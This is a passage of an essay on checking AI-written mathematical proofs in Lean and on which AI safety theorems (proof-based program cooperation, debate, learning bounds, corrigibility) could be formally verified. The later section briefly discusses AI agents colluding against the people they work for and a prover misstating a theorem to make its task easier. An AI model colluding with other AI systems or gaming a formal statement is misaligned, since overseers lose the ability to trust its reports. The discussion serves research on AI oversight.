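Finally, the claim can go in a short file of its own, preferably one that somebody else wrote before the proof existed. When OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, its Lean proof used the existing statement in Formal Conjectures with only superficial changes. Firsching and colleagues report that the repository's statements were also used to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem. A prover that doesn't choose the statement can't make its task easier without anyone noticing. But a short file can be misleading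 if it imports thousands of lines of unfamiliar definitions, as the one for the classification does. Definitions are easier to check when they link to their sources. In Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a 16-million-line library of algebraic geometry, every declaration has a tag linking to the passage it formalises.

### Is a hard proof evidence for its definitions?

Buzzard writes that by far the strongest evidence for the formal statement of the classification is that Axiom's system proved it. If the code for one of the 26 sporadic groups accidentally described a different group, the real one would be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no valid proof. A gap in any of the infinite families would also make the theorem false.

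This is a good argument against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but it doesn't work for mistakes that would make it weaker. If the list included a group that isn't simple, every finite simple group would still be on it. If one family included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial. A definition of "simple" that was too strict would also make the theorem easier to prove, because fewer groups would have to be on the list.

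The difficulty of the proof helps to rule out the more extreme of these mistakes, because a trivial statement would be unlikely to need 43.1 million lines. Axiom also had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, which suggests that its agents were working through the real mathematics. This evidence isn't conclusive, because agents that follow the published argument might never look for a shortcut. Asking another prover to find a very short proof would be an easy additional test.

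The extra groups need a different test, which is to prove that each group on the list is simple and has the right number of elements. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) does this for separate constructions of 15 of the 26 sporadic groups. A proof that these groups have the same structure as Tau Ceti's would be strong evidence for both sets of definitions. The number of elements is not always enough to identify a group, because two of the infinite families contain different groups of equal size. Höhn told these apart by counting classes of elements of order two.

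The proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture comes without a proof, so Buzzard's argument can't support its 10,000 lines of definitions. Anyone who wants to rely on them has to read and test them directly.

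## What changes when AI systems write most of the proofs?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times the length of mathlib. It came without a paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, before anyone could have read more than a tiny part of the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

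Checking an AI-written proof can take only a day, even for the most famous problem in mathematics. Understanding the proof or turning it into something other people can use takes much longer, and mathematicians disagree about how much of that work should come before publication.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published a four-question test for AI-written Lean code on his blog, Xena. Torres (2026) summarizes the questions in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the formal statement, and does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel? The communities' certificate contains an answer to each question, in the same order.

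Mathlib already contained a two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The hypothesis is about the complex numbers s at which the Riemann zeta function is zero. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. Mathlib's statement says that every zero has real part 1/2, except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians have long understood. It also excludes s = 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but must have a value in Lean.

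Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, dealt with much of the rest on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these results as of 22:05 UTC:

| Question | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does it compile? | Lean | All 175,187 files compiled without errors. |
| Does it prove that statement? | con-leche's comparison mode | All five theorems in the release matched. |
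| Does it prove that statement? | comparator | The statements and axioms matched, but the full run was unfinished. |
| Is the proof valid? | Axiom list | Only the three standard axioms appeared. |
| Is the proof valid? | leanchecker | Lean's kernel accepted every file. |
| Is the proof valid? | nanoda | It accepted the proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. |
| Is the proof valid? | con-leche | It accepted the proof after about three minutes on 64 threads. |
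| Is the proof valid? | lean4lean | It accepted every file, though five needed a higher limit on the number of steps. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel, run on the exported proof | Unfinished |

By the time of the certificate, comparator had confirmed the statement, and Lean's kernel and con-ron had accepted the exported proof. Dozens of people had also compiled the code, and all of them got the same export file.

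Compiling the proof would not have exposed a swapped definition, like the false `step` function in the Collatz example. To rule this out, community members wrote a separate file that imports only mathlib and states the hypothesis, and the two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Sutherland also ruled out an altered zeta function in mathlib by comparing the 8,322 compiled mathlib files on his machine with the official copies, byte for byte.

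The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 could not check the proof because it contains an inductive type they don't support, so Sutherland had to build a newer version of con-leche from source. This kind of failure is not evidence for or against the proof's validity, but it is a good reason to have several checkers available.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo, which also finished without errors by 21 November. Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code to run their checks, so an Anthropic product helped to check a proof that Anthropic's AI had helped to find. Other people don't have to trust that product, because both mathematicians published their logs and instructions, and anyone with about 100 GB of memory can repeat the main checks without compiling the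 project.

The certificate came so quickly largely because mathlib already contained the statement. The same tools can check Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but they can't determine whether its roughly 5,600 lines of definitions describe the right groups.

### Reading a proof that is already certified

A version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original's length, appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that one too. At a minute per line, reading it would take about eight working months, compared with about 140 working years for the original. The number of lines in an AI-written proof is evidently a poor guide to how much mathematics the proof needs.

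The 76,000 lines of Lean do not explain why the theorem is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for mathematicians with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second draft, dated 22 November, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, stated in classical language, and proves none of them outright. The missing proofs are in the Lean code, but nobody has yet written them up in a form that a number theorist would recognise.

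*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into 14 components. According to the guide, the difficulty lies in a single estimate about primes, and the hypothesis follows from that estimate by well-understood methods.

Other mathematicians are organising a GRH Polymath project, named after the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which the release also proves for a family of related functions. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, they aim to extract a readable proof from the verified code. In Polymath8, people who read Zhang's paper closely were both checking it and learning from it. In the GRH project the proof has already been checked, so people will read it only to understand it.

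The formal proof saved readers much of the checking that another proof now needs. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without Lean. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Somebody now has to work out whether those problems are real and, if so, whether Masullo can repair them.

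### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced on 4 September 2026, took Claude 11 days and has over 13.4 million lines. Buzzard, who had been leading his own project to formalise the theorem, checked the proof before the announcement. He ran the code in a sandbox, because AI-written code might do anything, and his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could not make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. The code compiled there, but it took nearly 20 times as long as mathlib. It also passed Comparator.

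Buzzard is continuing his own project, and explains why in Xena's *FLT* (2026), his response to the news. He has a grant of £1 million over five years. He had promised to reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s, and Claude went further by proving all of it. But he had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to mathlib, and to produce a document in which people could explore the modern proof. Claude formalised a different proof, following a 1995 account of the original argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Buzzard doubted that Anthropic would write the document, since the company would probably regard its job as done.

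He was enthusiastic about what the result meant for other work. If an AI system can formalise thousands of pages in 11 days, it could also check new research as people write it. Some papers in his field rely on results that are "known to the experts" but that nobody has written down, and a formal proof would show exactly which results those are. He has long worried about the state of the literature on the Langlands programme, a large body of theorems and conjectures connecting number theory with other areas, and he expects machines to flag the incomplete arguments "ruthlessly".

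### The sphere-packing code

Maryna Viazovska found the densest way to pack equal balls in 8-dimensional space, and then, with collaborators, in 24 dimensions. A group of mathematicians was formalising her work when the company Math Inc. used AI to complete the formal proof for 8 dimensions in early 2026. About a week later, in March, it announced the one for 24 dimensions. Hales puts the second proof at about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000.

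The original group still wanted a good formalisation of the 8-dimensional result. They tried to clean up the AI-written code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and threw the code away. They then redid the work with plenty of help from AI. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) tell this story in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* and accuse Math Inc. of trying to "hijack" the project. They concede that the company gave an impressive demonstration of the technology, but say that beyond this it contributed nothing to mathematics.

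This dispute was partly about manners and credit, but it also provides some evidence about how much work it takes to reuse a proof. Experts who needed the theorem had a correct proof freely available and still preferred to start again. They had to fit the result into a wider library, and a valid proof can lack lemmas that anyone else would want.

### Is an unused formal proof worth having?

The essay by Avigad and colleagues appeared on 16 October 2026, ten days after OpenAI released its 722 papers. Its seven authors include some of the most experienced people in the Lean community. They support formalising nearly all of mathematics but object to doing it as quickly as possible.

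They argue that confirming a theorem nobody seriously doubts adds almost nothing, so the value of formalising it has to come from what people can do with the code afterwards, such as generalising a result, connecting it to another field, or finding that a slightly different definition makes several proofs simpler. Code that is too long or too badly organised for any of this is worth little, even if it is certain to be correct. They think Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem probably has little lasting value for this reason.

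They go further and say a "lousy" formalisation is worse than none. A huge library that nobody uses would waste millions of dollars. It could also discourage people from doing the same work properly and damage the habits of cooperation that research depends on. They fear the field might never recover from such a failure.

The essay makes an exception for results that are in doubt. When OpenAI announced its solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, the written proof was mostly incomprehensible, and the Lean version is the main reason people believe it. The Riemann hypothesis, proved a month after the essay appeared, is an even clearer case. Almost nobody would have believed a 250,000-page proof by an AI system without a formal version, so the 17 million lines of that version were valuable even if no one ever reuses them.

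The claim about lasting damage is harder to assess. In both of the essay's main examples, people kept working on their own formalisation after the AI version appeared. But Buzzard has a five-year grant, and the sphere-packing group had already started. A student still choosing a topic might reasonably avoid a theorem that a company could formalise next week. The harm would then be projects that nobody began, and those would be very hard to count.

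None of the seven rejects AI-written mathematics as such. Johan Commelin and Kim Morrison had earlier proposed "merely true", the library with no human review. The essay's map of worthwhile projects, reproduced in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026), includes a library written entirely by AI. The seven also acknowledge that some of their closest colleagues strongly oppose any large-scale formalisation with AI.

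### The case for speed

Jared Lichtman launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project on 8 September 2026 to translate "all known math into formal code". He asks people to imagine the next trillion lines, which would be about 400,000 times the length of mathlib. Hales lists several steps that made such a plan conceivable. In January 2026, Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology, covering much of a standard textbook, after two weeks of work. In May, a group at Meta formalised a large part of 26 textbooks. By comparison, Hales's Flyspeck project took 20 work-years to produce half a million lines.

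Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes himself as probably the worst student in a Lean course he took in late 2025. He estimates that about ten hours of classes still taught him enough to check that an AI system had formalised his papers correctly. In early 2026, he and a colleague had two of their joint papers formalised in Lean within a month. More than a dozen people in his research community have since done the same.

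Taylor works on partial differential equations, where a paper of more than 100 pages typically splits into five or six largely separate parts that have to fit together at the end. Formalising each part as he goes gives him a "checkpoint", so he can try riskier ideas in the next part without worrying that the previous one will turn out to be wrong. The code doesn't need to be elegant for this, and nobody else has to look at it. Taylor agrees that work at mathlib's standard probably gives the deepest understanding of a theorem, but he uses quick autoformalisation to find out whether something is true.

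This is compatible with most of the October essay, because Taylor's theorems are new and could be wrong. The disagreement is about formalising the existing literature in bulk. A fast and ugly formalisation could still find errors like the one in Roby's paper and show how common they are. But its definitions might not match those in any other library, so each later project would have to translate them or start again.

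Reusable code can also be written quickly. Taylor's collaborator David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to write a library for Banach lattices, a topic in analysis, and planned it for reuse from the start. The core theory was in place within two months, and he then began to teach others how to contribute. A human expert chose how to organise the library, which may matter more than whether a person or an AI wrote the proofs.

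### Mathlib's rules for AI-written code

Mathlib allows contributors to use AI, but the Lean community's contribution guide requires them to name the tools in the pull request, explain how they used them, and understand all the code well enough to vouch for it. The guide says that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell short of mathlib's standards "by a large margin". It asks people who want to help without learning to write Lean by hand not to open pull requests, because reviewing them would burden the maintainers more than it would benefit the library.

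The maintainers have good reason to be strict, since they agree to maintain accepted code indefinitely, including when Lean or another part of the library changes. This commitment appears in the Lean community's *Mathlib's values*, along with the slogan "zero `sorry`s is a starting point, not an end point".

Enforcement depends mostly on contributors' honesty. The guide gives no way to detect undisclosed AI use and no penalty for it, and there seem to be no published figures on how often maintainers reject pull requests under the policy. When the community discussed disclosure in September 2025, Niels Voss pointed out that authors will have a reason to lie if reviewers treat a pull request worse simply because its author used AI. Others wanted disclosure mainly because it helps reviewers decide what to look for and what feedback would be useful.

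The guide's judgement of AI-written code may already be out of date, since Taylor reports that the code's quality improved dramatically between February and November 2026. But even with better code, the requirement that somebody understands it would remain, and the maintainers would still have to look after it.

### Tau Ceti, Palomar and Lean Pool

If mathlib accepts only what people understand, most AI-written mathematics has to go elsewhere. Several new projects accept it, with different levels of guarantee about the code.

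Tau Ceti, which launched in July 2026, is a library in which AI systems write all the code. Its sponsors are the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean. People write "roadmaps" of the definitions and theorems that an area needs, and AI agents implement these roadmaps. Other AI agents review each pull request using human-written instructions. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative's *Tau Ceti*, the project's own description, describes these instructions as adversarial. The reviewing agent must look for misstated definitions, vacuous theorems and difficulties that the author has moved elsewhere instead of solving. It must also assess names, generality and duplication, much as a mathlib reviewer would.

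The Tau Ceti library builds on mathlib and follows its design decisions. Nothing goes back into mathlib automatically, but people may improve material from Tau Ceti and submit it themselves. The organisers argue that being first with a "correct, formal, and reusable" version does not stop anyone from writing a better one later. They will still delete material that gets in the way of a student's project, which suggests that they take the risk of discouraging people seriously.

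The organisers also admit that AI-written definitions can't be trusted at first. They plan to build trust in each definition by proving many further theorems that use it, since a wrong definition should eventually lead to a result that mathematicians know is false. This should catch many mistakes, but it could miss a definition that is too narrow, because the theorems about it would all be true. An AI reviewer might also share the author's misunderstanding, particularly if both use the same model. The organisers are building tools that compare reviews, with both people and AI systems as judges, to measure review quality.

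Palomar is a public registry of results, not an attempt to build a library. Kim Morrison launched it in August 2026, according to Lean FRO's *About* page. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) compares it to a preprint server for Lean proofs. An author submits the challenge and solution files that comparator requires, along with a plain-language description that includes details such as how the author used AI.

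After comparator has checked the two files, a language model judges whether the ordinary-language description appears to match the formal statement. The model can make mistakes, so this match is less certain than the validity of the proof. Tao stresses that Palomar is not a peer-reviewed journal and does not assess whether a result is new or interesting. As a trial, he registered his own formal proof of Sendov's conjecture, a statement about polynomials.

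About 38 of the Lean files in OpenAI's October release did not contain a statement of the paper's main theorem, which was one complaint about the release. Palomar would have addressed this complaint, because readers can open the challenge file in a Palomar entry and see what the author proved.

| Project | Who writes the code | Do all the parts have to fit together? | Who keeps it working |
|---|---|---|---|
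| mathlib | People, who must disclose any use of AI | Yes | The maintainers, indefinitely |
| Tau Ceti | AI agents, following roadmaps by people | Yes | AI agents |
| Lean Pool | People or AI systems | No | Lean Pool |
| Palomar | People or AI systems | No | Nobody, since each entry refers to a fixed version of the code |

Lean Pool archives finished projects, most of them independent of each other, and gives priority to those that Palomar has already registered. An author can therefore register a proof as soon as it passes checking and find out later whether anyone wants to maintain it.

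### What is scarce now

Writing proofs used to be the most laborious part of building a formal library but now often takes the least work. The people who can judge the proofs have too little time. Mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025, compared with 1,065 a year earlier. Over roughly the following year, the number of contributors grew faster than the number of reviewers.

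These figures don't show how much of the pressure comes from AI. Many open pull requests are waiting for their authors, and the September 2025 count predates most of the advances described here. In an essay on the problem, thequantummilkman could not find statistics on AI-written submissions to mathlib over time and relied on maintainers' reports of increasing spam.

Better data comes from outside mathematics. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying databases, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Lamb thinks most of the new pull requests were almost certainly generated from short prompts, with little or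 no human review.

Lamb used to feel that everyone who opened a pull request deserved a proper review, because the work involved showed that they cared about the project. That reasoning no longer holds when writing a change takes less effort than reading it. Mathlib may have fared better than DataFusion, which is not a mathematics library, because fewer people know Lean. But the kernel would not protect mathlib from the same problem, because AI-written proofs usually arrive already checked and reviewers still have to decide whether the library needs them.

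More computing power would relieve some other shortages. Buzzard could not compile the Fermat proof until Anthropic lent him a machine, and Tau Ceti's organisers worry that the cost of running AI agents will exclude some people. But computing power won't produce more specialists who know what a sporadic group or a zeta function should be, or who can tell a useful general theorem from a useless one. These specialists also have to explain the new proofs, starting with the Riemann hypothesis.

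In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how research should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that subject experts guide the building and maintenance of reusable formal libraries, and that formal proof supplement existing practice. It also recommends crediting people for taking part in large collaborations. Polymath's junior participants and the Freiman–Ruzsa volunteers could not count on such credit.

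## Which theorems in AI safety could be machine-checked?

Lean can check theorems about idealised agents and about learning from examples, and by late 2026 people had formalised several of each kind. It can't check the experiments or informal arguments in AI safety research. People's doubts about the theorems are mostly about whether the definitions describe real AI systems, which Lean can't check either.

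### What a checker could do with a safety claim

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, includes claims of very different kinds. One is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about idealised agents. If an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, it behaves as if maximising the average value of some numerical score. One condition is that the agent never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lean can check that the conclusion follows from the conditions, but not whether a particular AI system satisfies them.

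Theorems about learning describe how well a system trained on examples will do on new ones. Lean can check these in full too, although they depend on an assumption about where the new examples come from.

Lean could check only part of an experimental finding. Levine reports that the length of software tasks that AI systems complete about half the time has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Lean could check the calculation behind that figure, but not whether the researchers recorded the results correctly or chose tasks that resemble real work.

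Levine also argues conceptually that institutions may drift away from human interests as AI agents replace the people in them. The argument's premises are that competition pushes people to delegate decisions to systems they don't understand, and that large institutions have served human interests partly because they consist of humans. Somebody could write these premises as axioms and have Lean derive the conclusion. Lean would list the axioms, but critics would still dispute the same premises.

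### Two programs that cooperate by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two players who choose independently both defect and get 0.

The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other.

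The reason is Löb's theorem. Write □S for "Peano arithmetic can prove S". This is itself a statement about numbers, because proofs can be coded as numbers. Löb's theorem says that if Peano arithmetic can prove "□S implies S", then it can prove S. Now let S be "both FairBots cooperate":

1. If a proof of S exists, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. So □S implies S.
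2. This reasoning uses only facts about how the two programs run, so Peano arithmetic can carry it out.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove S.
4. Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about what programs do, so both FairBots cooperate.

For the same reason, no opponent can exploit FairBot. It cooperates only after it has found a proof that the opponent will too.

Löb's theorem seems to give something for nothing, but its proof is short. A standard trick of self-reference produces a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then S is true". Assume, as the theorem does, that Peano arithmetic can prove "□S implies S":

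1. If L has a proof, Peano arithmetic can check that proof, and so can prove "L has a proof".
2. Combining this with L gives a proof of S. So if L has a proof, S has one too.
3. By assumption, S is then true. So if L has a proof, S is true.
4. That is exactly what L says, so this argument is a proof of L.
5. Since L has a proof, S follows from step 3.

Peano arithmetic can carry out all five steps itself. The first one looks harmless, but it later took most of the work in Lean.

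### What a Lean version has to define

It is tempting to formalise the cooperation argument like this:

```
theorem fairbots_cooperate (Box : Prop → Prop) (both : Prop)
    (search : Box both → both)
    (loeb : (Box both → both) → both) : both :=
  loeb search
```

Here `Box` should mean "provable" and `both` should mean "both FairBots cooperate". Lean accepts the theorem, which uses no axioms, but nothing in it represents a program. `loeb` also misstates Löb's theorem, which requires Peano arithmetic to *prove* the implication, while `loeb` only requires the implication to be true. Given `search`, assuming `loeb` is equivalent to assuming `both`, so the theorem assumes its own conclusion.

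A faithful formalization has to define programs and what they do when they play each other. It also needs the language and axioms of arithmetic, a definition of proof, and an encoding of programs and proofs as numbers. It must limit the proof search, because a program that searches forever never makes a move.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines all of this in Lean. Its version of FairBot, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), considers only proofs of up to k symbols. The paper proves that two copies of DupocBot cooperate when k is large enough. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents wrote most of it in about two months, but the researchers designed the definitions and statements themselves. To understand what the theorems mean, a reader has to study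 ten definitions and an existing library of logic.

With these definitions in place, the formal statement of a new result can be very short. One example is the outcome when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. CupodBot is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. Swapping the two words in a proof gives another proof of the same length, so either both programs' searches succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed, because DupocBot would then have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect. So both searches fail, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This result settled a published open problem for the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues chose.

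They also studied how 12 programs play each other and themselves, and proved the outcome of 69 of the 78 pairings. The other nine depend on an open question about how long certain proofs have to be. For example, DupocBot may need to prove that its opponent's search for a proof will fail. Even if no proof of up to k symbols exists for the opponent to find, it may be impossible to prove this within k symbols.

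An earlier Lean version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs and their 45 pairings. People wrote the original proofs, and an AI pipeline then proved 40 of the 45 again without help. Duclaux and colleagues also cite A. M. Berns's library Formalized Agent Foundations, which covers programs that search for proofs of any length.

### What the cooperation theorem leaves untested

Nobody runs these proof searches. A search through all proofs of up to k symbols would eventually finish, but Duclaux and colleagues call it computationally impractical, so they prove what the programs would do. They also show that two DupocBots cooperate when k is above some threshold, but they don't calculate the threshold. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

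Unlike these programs, a language model doesn't choose its actions by searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic, and it usually can't inspect the model it is dealing with. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also studied programs that have only approximate information about their opponent. In one set of simulations, a program cooperated if it assigned at least 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. As transparency rose from 0.47 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, the programs went from never cooperating to always cooperating. Lean's kernel checked the paper's theorems about how the programs play, but the simulations ran outside Lean, so this finding is experimental. The sharp jump may depend on the eight programs the researchers chose.

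The theorem also doesn't establish whether cooperation is good, because the same mathematics applies to helpful cooperation and to collusion. Levine presents cooperation as a way for AI agents to avoid a bad outcome, but warns that they could also collude against the people they work for. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about collusion, since some safety methods rely on one AI system reporting another's mistakes.

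### Debate with a limited judge

In debate, one of those methods, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question too complex for a person to check directly, and a human judges the argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that a certain form of debate requires little work from the judge, and they published a Lean version of their main theorem.

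In the Lean code, the debaters are Alice and Bob, and the judge is Vera. Alice carries out a long task in which some steps depend on human judgement. At each of these steps, she estimates the probability that a person would say yes, and a random draw with that probability decides the answer. Bob can object to any step, which ends the debate. Vera then puts that question to people many times and compares their answers with Alice's estimate. If Bob never objects, Alice's final answer stands.

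For example, a researcher might ask for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters read only that study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

The theorem covers tasks of up to T steps that end in yes or no. If the right answer is yes and Alice follows the protocol, Vera says yes with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If the right answer is no and Bob follows the protocol, Vera says yes with probability at most 2/5, whatever Alice does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors less likely. The honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computation. The number of questions Vera must ask depends on a number K, but not on the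 length of the task.

K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in human judgement. If no judgement's probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K times that amount. For example, suppose a plan succeeds only if people approve each of 1,000 steps. If the chance of approval drops from 100% to 99.9% at every step, the plan's chance of success drops from 100% to about 37%, so K has to be more than 600. The number of questions grows with K², and this plan would need far more questions than it has steps. Even when K is 1, the constants in the paper require about 20 million answers to settle one objection.

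The Lean version has seven main files, and the protocol itself takes fewer than 20 lines. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, it counts questions to the human judges but not other computing time or memory, so it proves a little less than the paper in that respect. However, it needs a slightly weaker assumption about K, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. Some constants also differ, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones.

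Irving (2023) announced the code on the Lean community's chat forum in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, and called the result "a fairly simple theorem". Its correctness was never the main doubt, and the main purpose of formalising it, according to the paper, was to learn Lean.

The open problems listed in the paper are mostly about the theorem's assumptions rather than its proof, and the Lean version makes the same assumptions. The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question. It treats human answers as random but not as systematically wrong. It also covers only tasks that people could have checked by reading every step, given enough time.

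Irving noted that the basic definitions were now ready for later results, and at least two papers are candidates. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) deals with dishonest arguments too complicated for an honest opponent to refute efficiently. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate the judge has to read.

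### Learning theory

Lean projects have covered more of learning theory than of any other area discussed here. One simple theorem in learning theory concerns a system that picks a rule from a fixed list after seeing some examples. If there are 1,000 rules and 10,000 independent examples, with 99% probability every rule's error rate on new cases is within about 2.5 percentage points of its error rate on the examples.

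*From Agents to Axioms* describes FormalSLT, a Lean library with 412 theorems and lemmas in about 20,000 lines. The library covers several more general ways to bound the same gap. Sonoda and colleagues had formalised one of them in 2025, according to the references in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026). That paper extends this work to the behaviour of statistical methods on very large samples. In *Weekly reads*, Alonso (2026) lists a November 2026 paper by Dhruv Gupta on formalising the fundamental theorem of statistical learning in three weeks. The theorem identifies exactly which sets of yes-or-no rules a system can learn reliably from examples.

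Few people doubted these textbook theorems, but they are hard to apply to modern AI systems. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters amounts to a list of 2 to the power of 16 billion rules. For that list, the simple theorem above gives no information unless there are more than five billion examples. Better bounds exist, but the usual ones also assume that new cases come from the same source as the examples. Safety researchers often worry about cases that don't, for example when a system behaves well in testing but badly in a new situation.

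### Theories of agents

By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove "□S implies S" (if S is provable, then S is true) for every statement S could prove everything, including contradictions. A consistent system therefore can't prove this principle for every statement. This would be a problem for an AI system that had to decide whether to trust a successor that reasons in the same way. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used the proof assistant HOL4 to implement a version of the principle by adding a strong assumption about infinite sets.

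There seem to be no published formal versions of several other well-known results:

- **Logical induction** is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The probabilities behave like share prices. The main condition is that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profit.
- **Power-seeking theorems**, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, show that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open.
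- **Corrigibility** means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves this exactly for a simple game with an off switch. For agents that create copies of themselves, it bounds the probability of a safety violation, provided that they have learned their goals and can plan with only small errors.
- **World-model theorems** say what an agent must know to do well. Levine describes one by Richens and Everitt. If an agent performs almost as well as possible under many different changes to its environment, an observer can work out from its choices roughly what causes what in that environment.

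The last proof is a good candidate because it recovers the causal model piece by piece. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. An observer gradually changes how common the condition is and notes when the agent switches treatment. Because the observer knows the agent's goal, they can infer from the switching point how effective the agent takes each treatment to be. The proof repeats this step for every part of the model.

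The table gives a rough judgement of how well each result suits formalisation.

| Result | Formal version | Length of the statement | Are the definitions agreed? | Does it split into parts? | Was correctness the main doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with a limited judge | Lean, 2023 | Short, plus the protocol | Mostly, except for the model of human judgement | Into a few lemmas | No |
| Cooperation by proof | Lean, 2026 | One line per pairing, plus ten definitions | Mostly, but the proof system is a choice | Yes, by pairing | Partly |
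| Trust in one's own proofs | HOL4, 2015 | Short, but it needs a model of HOL inside HOL | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Learning bounds | Lean, 2025–2026 | Short | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logical induction | None known | Medium | Yes | Yes, since many properties follow separately from one condition | No |
| Power-seeking | None known | Medium | No, "power" is disputed | Partly | No |
| Corrigibility | None known | Long | No | Partly | No |
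| World models | None known | Long | Mostly | Yes | No |

The last column shows the biggest difference from the Kepler conjecture, whose proof twelve referees could not certify. Most of these safety theorems have much shorter proofs, and people who reject the conclusions usually reject the assumptions. Logical induction looks like the best target among the results with no formal version, because its central definition is settled and contributors could divide up the work of proving its consequences.

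### What a volunteer project would need

AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines on cooperation, so volunteers would be more useful choosing, testing and explaining the definitions than writing proofs.

The project should start with a problem that splits into many separate questions, as the Equational Theories Project did. The table of program pairings is one example. Adding a thirteenth program would create 13 new questions, and a volunteer could propose a program without understanding the existing proofs. Levine's public list of open problems in the mathematics of AI safety could supply other targets.

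A safety researcher has to judge whether each formal definition, such as that of "corrigible", matches what the field means by the word, and a Lean expert has to check the definitions for mistakes that come from Lean's conventions. Ideally the original theorem's author would answer questions too, as Scholze did for the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Few people know both Lean and agent theory, so reviewers would probably be even harder to find than they are for mathlib.

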